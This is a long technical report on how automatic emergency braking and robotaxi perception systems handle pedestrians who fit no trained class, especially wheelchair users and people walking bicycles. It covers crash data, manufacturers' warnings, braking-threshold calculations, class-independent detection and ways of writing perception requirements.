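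Police reports are also incomplete. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* estimates that NHTSA's police-reported data miss about 16 percent of non-fatal pedestrian injuries and 37 percent of cyclist injuries. These omissions cancel out in a comparison of cars with and without AEB only if police miss the same share in each group. They may miss more in the AEB group, because AEB also makes impacts gentler and people are less likely to report gentle impacts. Some of the crashes that AEB appears to prevent may therefore have happened but gone unreported.

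Neither study gives results for wheelchair users. People walking bicycles are even harder to study, since an analyst would have to pick them out from other pedestrians by reading the crash descriptions.

### Robotaxi crash rates

The most detailed comparison of automated driving systems with human drivers comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million miles (91 million km) that the company's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

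The crash rate for human drivers is an estimate from police crash data and traffic volumes in the same cities. Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report theirs, so Kusano and colleagues raised the human rate to allow for missing reports. The size of that adjustment is disputable but hardly affects the conclusion. If the true human rate were a third lower than they assumed, the reduction for pedestrians would still be 88 percent.

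The authors have an interest in a good result, but the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can check the number of Waymo crashes against NHTSA's public reports. The result is good evidence that these cars injure far fewer pedestrians than average drivers do on the same kinds of street. It is weak evidence about other companies' robotaxis, and it is not comparable to the 27 percent for pedestrian AEB, which backs up a driver instead of replacing one.

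Kusano and colleagues report crash types for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not for wheelchair users, whose crashes would probably be too few for a separate comparison. Even if human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the distance the robotaxis drove, and one in a hundred of those pedestrians used a wheelchair, only one such crash would be expected. If a robotaxi fleet had none, the reason could be that its software recognises wheelchairs well, or it could be chance.

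### How many wheelchair users die

These deaths are hard to count in American records. FARS can identify them only if the police mention the wheelchair. Death certificates follow the international classification of diseases, which counts people in wheelchairs and pushchairs as pedestrians and does not separate them from the rest. *QuickStats* (2023) puts total pedestrian deaths in 2021 at 8,392. NHTSA's count for the same year is roughly 1,000 lower, mainly because FARS leaves out deaths on private land, such as driveways and car parks.

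Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, dealt with the missing cases by capture–recapture, a method that biologists developed to count animals. It needs two incomplete lists of the same population. If one list has *n*₁ names, the other has *n*₂, and *m* names are on both, the estimated total is:

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

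With 40 deaths on one list, 30 on the other and 20 on both, the estimated total is 60. Together the lists contain 50 different people, so about 10 are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a death more likely to be on the other. If conspicuous crashes attract both journalists and careful police work, the true total is higher than the estimate.

Kraemer and Benton used FARS and newspaper reports as their two lists. They estimated that about 528 wheelchair users died as pedestrians from 2006 to 2012, or 75 a year. That is 2.07 deaths a year for every 100,000 wheelchair users, 36 percent above the pedestrian death rate of the whole population. Among men aged 50 to 64, the rate for wheelchair users was 75 percent higher than for other men. These rates are per person, so if wheelchair users cross fewer roads than other people, the difference in risk per crossing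 is even larger.

In about three quarters of the crashes, there was no record of the driver braking or swerving. Some drivers probably did, but many seem not to have reacted at all, which is when AEB is most useful. The deaths happened before pedestrian AEB was widespread, so they can't show whether it works for wheelchair users, but they are evidence that wheelchair users, who are left out of AEB tests, had more to gain from it than the average pedestrian.

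### How an average hides a small group

Suppose that 1 percent of the pedestrians in crashes use wheelchairs, that a braking system does nothing for them, and that it prevents 30 percent of crashes for everyone else. The overall reduction is:

0.99 × 30% + 0.01 × 0% = 29.7%

The system has failed the whole group, but the average has changed by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if the system doubled the group's crashes, the average would still be 28.7 percent.

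No ordinary study could detect such a change. Suppose that cars without the system have 750 pedestrian crashes and an equal number of cars with it have 525. The reduction is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, accounting only for chance, is about 22 to 37 percent. The study could not distinguish a reduction of 29.7 percent from one of 30 percent.

Researchers would have to analyse wheelchair users separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction in crashes with wheelchair users, they would need roughly 250 such crashes, split between otherwise similar cars with and without the system. If wheelchair users account for 1 percent of pedestrian crashes, researchers would have to collect about 25,000 pedestrian crashes. A single insurer or carmaker would struggle to collect that many. PARTS, with its 98 million vehicles, may already have enough, provided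 that the police reports behind its data record who was using a wheelchair.

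## How do developers handle people who fit no class?

Carmakers warn drivers that the braking system may miss people who fit no class, and they change the software so that it misses fewer of them. The warnings do little for these people. One of the simplest software changes is to add up the scores of all the classes that contain people before deciding whether to brake.

### What owner's manuals warn about

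Toyota's *PCS (Pre-Collision System)*, Honda's *CMBS™ Limitations*, Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, Volvo's *Detecting obstacles with City Safety* and Nissan's manual for the 2025 Leaf each list situations in which AEB may fail. In the table, a dash means the manual does not name such people.

| Person | Toyota | Honda | Nissan | Kia | Volvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | May miss | May miss | – | – | – |
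| Pushing a pushchair | May miss | May miss | May miss | – | – |
| Pushing a wheelchair | May miss | – | – | – | – |
| Using a wheelchair | – | May miss, as an unusual vehicle | Does not detect | May miss people with "impaired mobility" | – |
| Riding a scooter | – | – | Does not detect | – | – |
| Short | May miss under 1 m | May miss under 1 m | Does not detect "small" pedestrians | May miss | Cannot see under 80 cm |
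| Bending or crouching | May miss | May miss | Does not detect | May miss | – |
| Carrying large objects | May miss | May miss | May miss | – | Cannot see |
| In reflective clothing | – | – | – | – | – |

For some entries marked with a dash, the manufacturer does give a broader warning. Kia mentions clothing or equipment that makes a person hard to detect, and Toyota mentions white objects that look extremely bright. Either warning could cover a road worker in reflective strips, but a driver would have to guess whether it does.

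Toyota's system recognises a bicycle only while someone is riding it, and it may not recognise a person walking a bicycle as a pedestrian. Honda's system has the same gap. Honda's *About Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)* describes the target as "someone riding a bicycle (moving bicycle)". In Tempe, Uber's software could not consistently classify a person walking a bicycle.

Volvo says its software needs clear outlines of the head, arms, shoulders, legs and torso, together with "normal human movements". A pushchair or a large box causes trouble by hiding part of the outline, and a wheelchair user's legs do not make the expected movements. Mazda gave a similar rule for an older model, the 2023 MX-30, whose camera detects people between 1 and 2 m tall if it can make out the head, both shoulders or the feet. Most adults in wheelchairs would meet the height requirement, but the chair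 could still obscure the outline.

Other manuals are much vaguer. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist* names no particular kind of person and adds that its list of limitations is not exhaustive. Tesla's *Intelligent Assisted Driving Limitations*, which covers a system that also steers, mentions "pedestrians, bicyclists, and other road users" among the situations in which the driver may have to intervene. That covers everybody outside a car, so the driver can't tell from it who is at greater risk.

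### What a warning establishes

A specific warning is good evidence that the manufacturer knew of a weakness, or at least expected one. After a crash, Toyota could hardly claim that it had not considered a person pushing a wheelchair. But none of the manuals gives a failure rate, so "may miss" could mean one failure in five encounters or one in 5,000.

Nissan's warning probably means that drivers can't count on a Leaf to brake for a child, though read literally it means that the car never does. Euro NCAP tests cars with a child dummy, so a car that never braked for children would lose points that most manufacturers want.

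A dash in the table also doesn't mean that the system will detect the person. Honda does not mention reflective clothing, yet the 2023 Honda CR-V did not slow for a dummy with reflective strips in the IIHS night tests. A system may also respond to a person whom a warning seems to cover. Volvo's warning about large objects could be read to include a pushed bicycle, but a Volvo with City Safety avoided Thatcham Research's dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

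The warnings are a weak safety measure because they reach the wrong person at the wrong time. AAA (2025) advises drivers to read the manual and never to rely on pedestrian detection to prevent a crash. This is sound advice, but an attentive driver will brake for a woman in a wheelchair without having read the list, and reading it doesn't help an inattentive driver see her. The woman herself cannot know which manual applies to the approaching car.

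### Adding classes and collecting rare examples

When a network misses certain people, developers add a class for them or widen an existing one, then train the network on labelled examples until it recognises them. Ni and colleagues did this for their thermal cameras, with separate classes for people with bicycles, pushchairs and wheelchairs, and got high overall scores at one junction.

Test cars encounter some of these people so rarely that developers also create artificial examples. Waymo (2026) presented a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates driving scenes and the lidar points a car would record in them. Its demonstrations include a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Developers choose what to put in each scene, so they should need fewer human annotators to label it. Zhang and colleagues describe similar academic work that uses image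 generators to add artificial pedestrians to training data.

Waymo claims that the simulated scenes are realistic. However, a simulator trained on recordings has the same gaps as those recordings. If they include nobody like Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, the simulated wheelchair users will probably all move forwards.

The list of rare cases is also open-ended. Vanhoucke's talk about Waymo's work, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, gives toddlers on the loose, stray cyclists and falling skateboarders as examples. A falling skateboarder goes from rider to person on the ground in about a second, so even a long list of classes would not settle which one applies. More data makes surprises rarer, but the braking rule still has to handle those that remain.

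### Adding up the scores

Suppose a camera network looks at a man pushing a bicycle and gives these scores:

- pedestrian: 0.35
- cyclist: 0.35
- other: 0.30

If the car brakes only when a single class scores at least 0.5, it does not brake. But pedestrians and cyclists are both people, and the man can't be both at once, so the probability that he is a person is:

0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70

Even when the network's output is good evidence of a person, the braking rule discards it if no single human class reaches the threshold. A developer can avoid this by grouping all the human classes as vulnerable road users and applying the threshold to their total score.

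Adding classes without merging them can make the problem worse. Suppose the developer adds a class for people pushing bicycles, and the network now assigns 0.25 to that class, 0.25 to pedestrian, 0.20 to cyclist and 0.30 to other. The total probability that the object is a person is still 0.70, but the highest score for any single human class has fallen from 0.35 to 0.25.

The sum is valid only if the classes exclude each other and the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of objects with a score of 0.70 really are people. Some detectors score each class separately, so their totals can exceed 1. Because those scores are not probabilities, it is safer to train the network to give a separate score for "person" than to add them. Calibration is hardest to check for kinds of people who rarely appear in the data, because there are few examples to count.

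Some manufacturers use the same braking rules for pedestrians and bicycles. Toyota's system brakes for both straight ahead at 5 to 80 km/h, so mistaking one for the other should not affect whether it is allowed to brake. The manual does not specify whether the software adds the pedestrian and bicycle scores together. The difference can still matter in a Mazda, because *How to Use the Smart Brake Support (SBS)* gives an upper speed limit of about 80 km/h for pedestrians and none for bicycles.

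Cruise's robotaxis used a merged group when they chose how to respond to a collision.

### How sure must the car be?

The threshold of 0.5 in the example is arbitrary. A better one follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the car will hit a person unless it brakes, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a person. If braking fully prevents the harm, the expected costs are:

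- if the car brakes: (1 − *p*) × C_false
- if it does not: *p* × C_miss

Braking is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false activation, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If the scores in SMIRK, the open simulator program, were true probabilities, its threshold of 0.448 would imply that missing a pedestrian is only 1.2 times as bad as braking unnecessarily.

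The driver of a car with AEB may still brake. If an alert driver would prevent nine out of ten of the collisions the system misses, the expected harm from a miss falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold rises to 1 / 10.9, or about 9 percent. With nobody at the wheel, the threshold stays at 1 percent. Uber's car had a driver, but she was watching a television show, so the 1 percent threshold would have suited it better.

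The probability *p* also depends on where the object is going, and this is where merging has a real disadvantage. Suppose the man with the bicycle is beside the road. If he is a pedestrian, the software gives him a 10 percent chance of entering the car's path in the next two seconds. If he is a cyclist, he is faster and the chance is 40 percent. If the object is not a person, the chance of hitting someone is zero. Software that keeps the classes separate for prediction gets:

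*p* = 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.175

A merged class that assumes everyone moves like a walker gives *p* = 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. This is below the 9 percent threshold, so the car does not brake, although it would under the first calculation. If the merged class instead assumes everyone moves like a cyclist, *p* is 0.28, and the car will brake needlessly for many people who are standing on the pavement.

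Developers can avoid this loss by merging the classes when deciding whether a person is there and keeping them apart when predicting what the person will do. This takes more computation, since the software has to predict several paths for each uncertain object. A tracking history reduces the number of plausible paths, because an object that has moved at 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) for three seconds is probably not about to reach 20 km/h, whatever its class. Uber's revised software kept that history when the class changed.

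A single confident prediction can be dangerous even when the class is obvious. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox said that when another vehicle crept out of a driveway, its robotaxi, if travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h), could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what that vehicle would do and then be unable to avoid a collision. A system that had given some weight to the less likely path might have slowed earlier.

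### The price of needless braking

With a threshold as low as 0.01, 99 in 100 stops for objects right at that threshold would be needless, and some would cause crashes.

One such crash happened in San Francisco on 28 April 2024. A motorcycle was moving up between the lanes behind a Zoox test vehicle. According to a chronology that Zoox gave NHTSA, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. The braking seems to have contributed to the crash.

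Ordinary drivers complain about the same fault. Subaru's *EyeSight Warranty Extension* (2025) extends the warranty on parts of its braking system in models going back to 2013, and cites reports of "phantom braking" as one reason a customer might need it. Subaru's remedy is to replace parts that fail a diagnosis, so at least some of the needless braking comes from faulty hardware, which weakens the bulletin as evidence against a low threshold.

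Drivers may also switch the system off. In cars such as Toyotas and Teslas, it comes back on when the driver next starts the car, but a driver who disliked it enough could turn it off on every trip.

The choice between hard braking and nothing is also too crude. Suppose gentle braking costs a tenth as much as hard braking when it is needless, and prevents half the harm when it is needed. With the costs for a car with an alert driver (1 for needless hard braking and 9.9 for a miss), the two thresholds are:

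- gentle braking instead of none: 0.1 / (0.1 + 4.95) ≈ 2%
- hard braking instead of gentle: 0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15%

The car would brake hard at 17.5 percent, but at the 7 percent that the crude merged class produced, it would slow gently and have more time to check again. Toyota's system can already brake moderately while it warns the driver, but the manual mentions this only for vehicles ahead.

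Zoox has patented a more general version of the idea. According to Justia's *Patents Assigned to Zoox, Inc*, the computer simulates two or more possible actions and compares how they would affect safety, progress and comfort. The method also covers objects that might be hidden behind an obstacle. The patent does not show that Zoox uses the method in its vehicles.

Even a very low threshold doesn't protect someone whom the network confidently classifies as something else. If a network has learned in training to treat wheelchairs as background, it may give a wheelchair user a score of 0.001, and even a car set to brake at 0.01 won't brake. The formula assumes that the score is an accurate probability, and this assumption is most doubtful for the people the formula is supposed to protect.

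### Braking for anything solid

Class-independent detection avoids that assumption. The software detects that something is in the road and classifies it later or not at all.

An occupancy grid is the classic method. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates for each the probability that something is in it. Suppose that a cell above the road surface has a 1 percent chance of being occupied, which is odds of 1 to 99. A laser point then comes back from that cell, and such a return is 20 times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. Each return multiplies the odds by 20:

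| Laser returns from the cell | Odds that it is occupied | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 2 | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99 | 99% |

The calculation treats each sensor return as independent evidence. This is optimistic, since one cloud of spray can produce several returns. The result is the same for a person walking, a wheelchair user or a fallen tree. If the occupied cells lie in the car's path, the car can brake without classifying the object.

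Lidar suits this method because it measures distance directly, but most ordinary cars have only cameras and radar. Tesla, which relies on cameras, presented a network in 2022 that estimates occupancy from images. Tesla's manual does not specify whether emergency braking uses this network. This matters because, according to the manual, the car stops braking when it no longer detects the vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian ahead. That makes sense if the person has stepped clear, but if the camera software has only briefly lost track of them, a separate check that the space is still occupied could keep the brakes on.

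Ordinary cars already brake for unidentified obstacles at parking speed. At about 15 km/h or less, Mazda's system responds to an "obstruction", partly using ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance but don't identify objects. Tesla's cars can cut power or brake for any object directly ahead, such as a closed garage door, when the driver accelerates from below 16 km/h. Once its brakes act, a car doing 15 km/h can stop in about 1 m, and a needless stop rarely hurts anyone. Manufacturers require more evidence at 80 km/h because a needless stop could be fatal. Mazda even lists an animal or object on the road, along with metal objects and bumps, among the things that may set off its system at higher speeds.

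According to The Next Web (2026), Zoox uses a separate collision checker that has its own perception software and can veto a path the main system has planned. *Collision avoidance using an object contour* (Chen, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a Zoox patent for avoiding collisions based on an object's outline. This would not require classifying the object, but it is unclear whether the checker works this way.

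The benefit of a second system depends on how differently it fails. If the main system misses one person in 1,000 and the second independently misses one in 100, both miss only one in 100,000. But if both miss people who are low to the ground or hidden by a parked van, the second system adds almost nothing. Its false alarms nearly always add to those of the main system, since either system can stop the car.

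Class-independent detection has two other weaknesses. It can't distinguish a concrete block from a drifting plastic bag, so it risks more false activations. It also locates objects without predicting how they will behave. Comparing the grid from one moment to the next shows which cells are moving, but a child standing at the kerb, who may run into the road, looks as stationary as a litter bin.

### When the object stays unknown

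Software that detects an object but can't classify it still has to predict how it will move. Uber's software, dangerously, predicted that the object would stay still. A more cautious system treats the object as something that could be a person and might move, so the car slows down or leaves more room until the sensors show otherwise. Google's car waited for the woman chasing a duck, and Cruise programmed its cars to treat unidentified obstacles as possible vulnerable road users.

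Full caution is impractical, however. In two seconds a walker covers about 3 m and an e-scooter at 20 km/h about 11 m. A car that assumed every unidentified object could move as fast as the scooter would have to slow for any within 11 m of its path, which on many streets includes the whole pavement and the front gardens. It would drive through town very slowly, and drivers behind it would overtake in places where they shouldn't.

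A reasonable compromise is to base the car's response on movement. The car should give a little extra room to an unknown object that has not moved for ten seconds and is well clear of the lane. It should respond to an object moving towards the lane as it would to a pedestrian, because very few things that approach a road at walking pace are harmless. This rule would have been enough for Elaine Herzberg, whose sideways movement the sensors recorded for more than five seconds. It would do less for a wheelchair user waiting at the kerb, who may set off just as the car arrives.

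Developers also need to check whether such rules work, which average crash rates can't show. Zoox (2026) concedes that a measure based on severity and likelihood "is not sufficient to cover rare collision avoidance scenarios". The Next Web reports that the company therefore also keeps a set of test scenarios in which its robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver. This is the right kind of test because an average can't hide a failure involving one unusual person. Its value to wheelchair users depends on whether the scenarios include them.

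### Describing people in words

An open-vocabulary detector uses text descriptions instead of a fixed list of classes. One network turns each region of the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase such as "a person pushing a bicycle". Training on captioned pictures makes the numbers for an image and its description similar. The detector scores each phrase by how closely its numbers match the region's.

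Real systems use hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the region showing the man and his bicycle becomes (0.8, 0.6). The score is the sum of the products with each phrase's numbers, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Phrase | Its numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "a person pushing a bicycle" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| "a parked bicycle" | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
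| "a traffic cone" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

With some detectors, a developer who left out wheelchair users can add them by typing a phrase. Zhang and colleagues name two such detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, and consider the approach scalable because it needs no retraining. YOLO-World is the more plausible candidate for a car because it builds text matching into YOLO, a family of fast detectors.

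But the developer still has to think of the phrase, and different wordings for the same person can give different scores. In the example, the parked bicycle's score is uncomfortably close to that of the right answer. The scores are also similarities, not probabilities, so developers need to calibrate them before using them in the cost formula. A broad phrase such as "any person" covers groups the developer forgot, but it is effectively a merged class and has the same weakness in prediction.

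Vision-language models go further, because they can describe how the parts of a scene relate to each other. Such a model can in principle infer that the man is walking rather than riding the bicycle, and will therefore probably cross at walking pace. Its training data also includes pictures from far outside driving, where wheelchairs and dinosaur costumes are less rare.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model in the company's driving software that handles complex scenes needing more interpretation. It works alongside a fast "sensor fusion encoder", which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to detect objects. Waymo (2026) claims that the combination lets its cars navigate rare and complex situations.

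The reason for the division is speed. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. If a slow model took one second to answer, a car at 40 km/h would travel 11 m before it did, more than the car's stopping distance. The model can help when the car sees a wheelchair user from 80 m away, but it would answer too late if the wheelchair user rolled out from between two vans.

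In that emergency the car depends on the fast part, which divides the scene into separate objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones. The software therefore has to assign each person to a class again, when it has the least time to do so. Waymo's design may reduce the problem, because the fast part also passes on embeddings, lists of numbers that describe an object in more detail than a label. A standing person and a wheelchair user who are both labelled "pedestrian" can have different embeddings, and the rest of the software can learn to treat them differently. Engineers can't easily read these numbers, though, so they can only find out whether the car responds properly to a wheelchair user by testing it with one.

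## Can a requirement be written that leaves nobody out?

One sentence can include everyone outside a car, as in NHTSA's order on crash reports. But engineers also have to show that a car meets the requirement, and they can test it with only some of those people. Any set of tests covers a smaller share of the requirement when the wording is broader.

### Examples in place of a definition

Programmers normally work from a written requirement, and testers check the finished program against it. Nobody has managed to write such a requirement for recognising a pedestrian in an image. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and calls an unambiguous definition an open issue. Engineers could write "person" instead of "pedestrian", but they would still have to specify what a person looks like to a camera.

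*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why such a requirement is so hard to write. An engineer might write that anything with a head, a torso, arms and legs in the right arrangement is a pedestrian. The rule is logically exact, but someone must still define a leg in terms of pixels, which is no easier than defining a pedestrian that way. The paper calls this the grounding problem. The rule would also not cover a wheelchair user with a blanket over her legs.

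Labelled images therefore take the place of the written requirement, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that they must meet the same standards, including correctness, consistency and completeness. If the images contain no wheelchair users, the requirement has a gap. This omission is easy to see in a written phrase such as "adults and children on foot", but very hard to spot in 100,000 images unless the reviewer already knows what to look for.

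In a four-page position paper from 2019, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues suggested extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for a concept such as "pedestrian". Developers would compare the dataset and the trained network with this benchmark to find what is missing. The check is sensible, but universal acceptance is unlikely because laws, crash records and datasets differ in how they classify wheelchair users. A developer could avoid the dispute by combining all the lists of who counts as a pedestrian and checking for everyone who appears on any of them.

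Even a dataset with every kind of person contains only some individuals of each kind. The talk *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* points out that no formal argument justifies generalising from a finite set of examples. A network trained on a thousand pictures of people pushing bicycles will probably recognise the next one, but the pictures do not prove that it will.

### A vehicle in the park

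Lawyers have a similar problem with general words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that every general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases" around it. In those cases, whoever applies the rule "must make a decision which is not dictated to him" by the facts, and must take responsibility for it.

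Hart also described a bad way to decide, in which a judge picks out some features of a standard vehicle and treats them as the definition whatever the consequences. If the features are that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, the rule bans an electric toy car and allows bicycles. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) gives a version in which the features are land use, four wheels and room for a person, so the park has to ban wheelchairs and admit helicopters. A network trained mostly on examples of upright people with visible legs may make much the same mistake by treating those features as necessary.

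Hart's remedy was to decide unclear cases by considering the rule's aims. A judge can do this after the event, with time to hear arguments, but a braking system has to act in a fraction of a second, with no understanding of why it brakes. The people who write the labelling rule and set the braking threshold therefore have to make the decision that Hart assigned to the judge, usually years before the car encounters the person.

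The comparison works less well for clear cases. In law, a person pushing a bicycle is clearly a pedestrian, yet Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing one, as a pedestrian. A detector's clear cases are those that resemble many of its training examples, and these may not be the clear cases of the word "pedestrian". A judge who has never seen a Segway at least knows that it is new, but a detector can give a wrong answer with a high score, so its scores don't reliably identify unclear cases.

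Hart's American critic Lon Fuller objected to treating interpretation as finding out what single words refer to. Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller asked about a working military truck set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule banned it without knowing the rule's purpose. His objection applies well to braking. A car must brake for a test dummy, which is not a person, and must not brake for a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. The aim is to avoid injuring people, and a requirement can state that aim more directly than by using the word "pedestrian".

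### Four ways to write the requirement

The table shows how four kinds of requirement would treat three people: a man walking a bicycle across the road, a man who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet (as in Treviranus's account), and a woman kneeling beside the road to mend a tyre.

| Requirement | Walking a bicycle | Moving backwards in a wheelchair | Kneeling to mend a tyre |
|---|---|---|---|
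| Brake for the people on this list | Included if listed | Included if wheelchair users are listed, but tests may only cover moving forwards | Probably not listed |
| Brake for any human not inside a vehicle | Included | Included | Included |
| Brake for anyone a human observer can see | Included | Included, but observers may misjudge his direction | Included by day, perhaps not at night |
| Brake for anything solid in the car's path or moving into it | Included | Included | Included only if she is in the path or moving towards it |

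**A list** is the easiest kind of requirement to test, because each entry can have its own dummy and its own pass mark. But no test can show that the list is complete. The woman with the tyre is an ordinary pedestrian in an unusual posture, so a list of kinds of people would not cover her. A list that also covers postures, directions and lighting soon becomes long, since ten kinds of people in four postures, moving in three directions by day and by night, give 240 combinations.

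Testers usually deal with this by sampling. For SMIRK, the simulated braking program, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of figure, position, distance, direction and speed to 25 scenarios. They describe these as covering every pair of values, such as a child together with a fast car. That can only be true if they excluded some pairs, because six figures and five directions alone make 30. Even testing every pair can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a child who is far away and running diagonally.

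**A wide definition** includes all three people. It has unclear edges, such as a driver with one leg out of the door, but they are few. The trouble is that a test result for "any human" says little about any particular group. Suppose a car meets 300 randomly chosen people and brakes for all of them. If its true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The testers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the car misses fewer than 1 percent of people overall. But if one person in 100 uses a wheelchair, the sample contains only three wheelchair users. A car that misses 60 percent of wheelchair users would still brake for all three in about 6 percent of such tests (0.4³). So even under a wide definition, testers have to list the groups they will examine separately.

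A requirement based on human performance needs no definition of a pedestrian. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) first tried the idea on an object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They developed it more fully in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They degraded photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 0.2 seconds each and said whether each one showed a car.

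The researchers measured how much each image had visibly changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found the point at which people began to do significantly worse. For frost, that point was 0.84 in a collection of ordinary photographs, so the requirement is that software must also not lose accuracy up to 0.84. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under visual noise that people tolerated. Hu and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true loss could have been as high as about 1.5 points.

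This is the only one of the four forms that researchers have turned into an automatic test with limits taken from measurements of people. But the test compares the software's accuracy on degraded images with its accuracy on clear ones. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 passes with an accuracy of 33 percent because it does equally badly on both. A detector that missed every wheelchair user in clear weather would also pass, as long as its accuracy was no lower in frost.

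The team also tested only the recognition of cars, and the limits depend on the images. For a collection of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. To use the method for unusual road users, researchers would have to show people pictures of them and require the software to find everyone the observers found. That would be useful, but somebody would have to choose the pictures, and the result would not show whether the software could find kinds of people who were left out.

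Human vision is also a poor standard for tasks that humans do badly. A driver may not see the kneeling woman on an unlit road, although lidar could detect her. Nearly everyone would recognise the man moving backwards as a person, but strangers have misunderstood where he is trying to go, so software that matched human performance could still predict the wrong path.

Like class-independent detection, a rule about the car's behaviour doesn't need object classes. The man with the bicycle and the man in the wheelchair are both solid and moving into the lane, so the car has to brake however it classifies them. Testers could check this with randomly shaped objects chosen after the developer has finished the software, which would make it hard to tune a car to a known dummy.

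They could not test the rule literally, though, because a car that brakes for everything solid also brakes for a cardboard box or a low branch. If the developer adds exceptions for harmless objects, the software has to classify objects again. The rule also does not protect the kneeling woman while she is beside the lane, where it treats her like any other stationary object.

A behavioural rule can also cover the software's consistency. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* expresses such rules in a formal language so that a computer can check recordings against them. Under one rule, if the software classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must keep classifying that object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 over the next five images. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian detected within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier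 position, which allows for someone getting off a bicycle.

This check doesn't require an annotator to identify the object. A similar rule for all classes would have flagged the software in Tempe, which alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for more than a second. It would not flag software that consistently classifies a wheelchair user as background.

None of the four is enough alone, but each can fill gaps left by the others. A wide definition is best for stating whom the car must protect, because it prevents a manufacturer from excluding somebody after a crash. The behavioural rule gives some protection to people nobody thought of. The tests still need a list, with a separate pass mark for each group on it.

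### A safety case that passed

SMIRK shows why the separate pass marks matter. Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for its pedestrian recognition, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for a stated use. They adapted most of its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues.

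The main requirement is that the car brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team broke this down into measurable limits:

- The software must identify at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 m.
- It must miss no more than 7 percent within 50 m.
- False positives within 80 m must not exceed 0.1 percent of images.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian in one image at most.

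The system must also recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance, as long as they are upright. It needs to work only on a country road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who keeps a constant speed and direction.

All three people in the comparison fall outside this. The kneeling woman is not upright, and the man in the wheelchair does not keep a constant direction. The man with the bicycle is upright, but the team treated bicycles as traffic and excluded them. To the team's credit, a reader can find this out, which is seldom possible for a commercial system.

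Two of the requirements conflict when a person looks unusual. One requires the software to identify pedestrians irrespective of appearance. The other requires it to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data, but the software can check only the resemblance. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image by about 97 percent and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the software rejects an object as an anomaly if the error is above a set limit.

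Before this check, the program stretches the part of the image containing the object to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the training data. A wheelchair user, who is much wider for her height than someone standing, would come out unnaturally tall and thin, which would probably make the program more likely to reject her.

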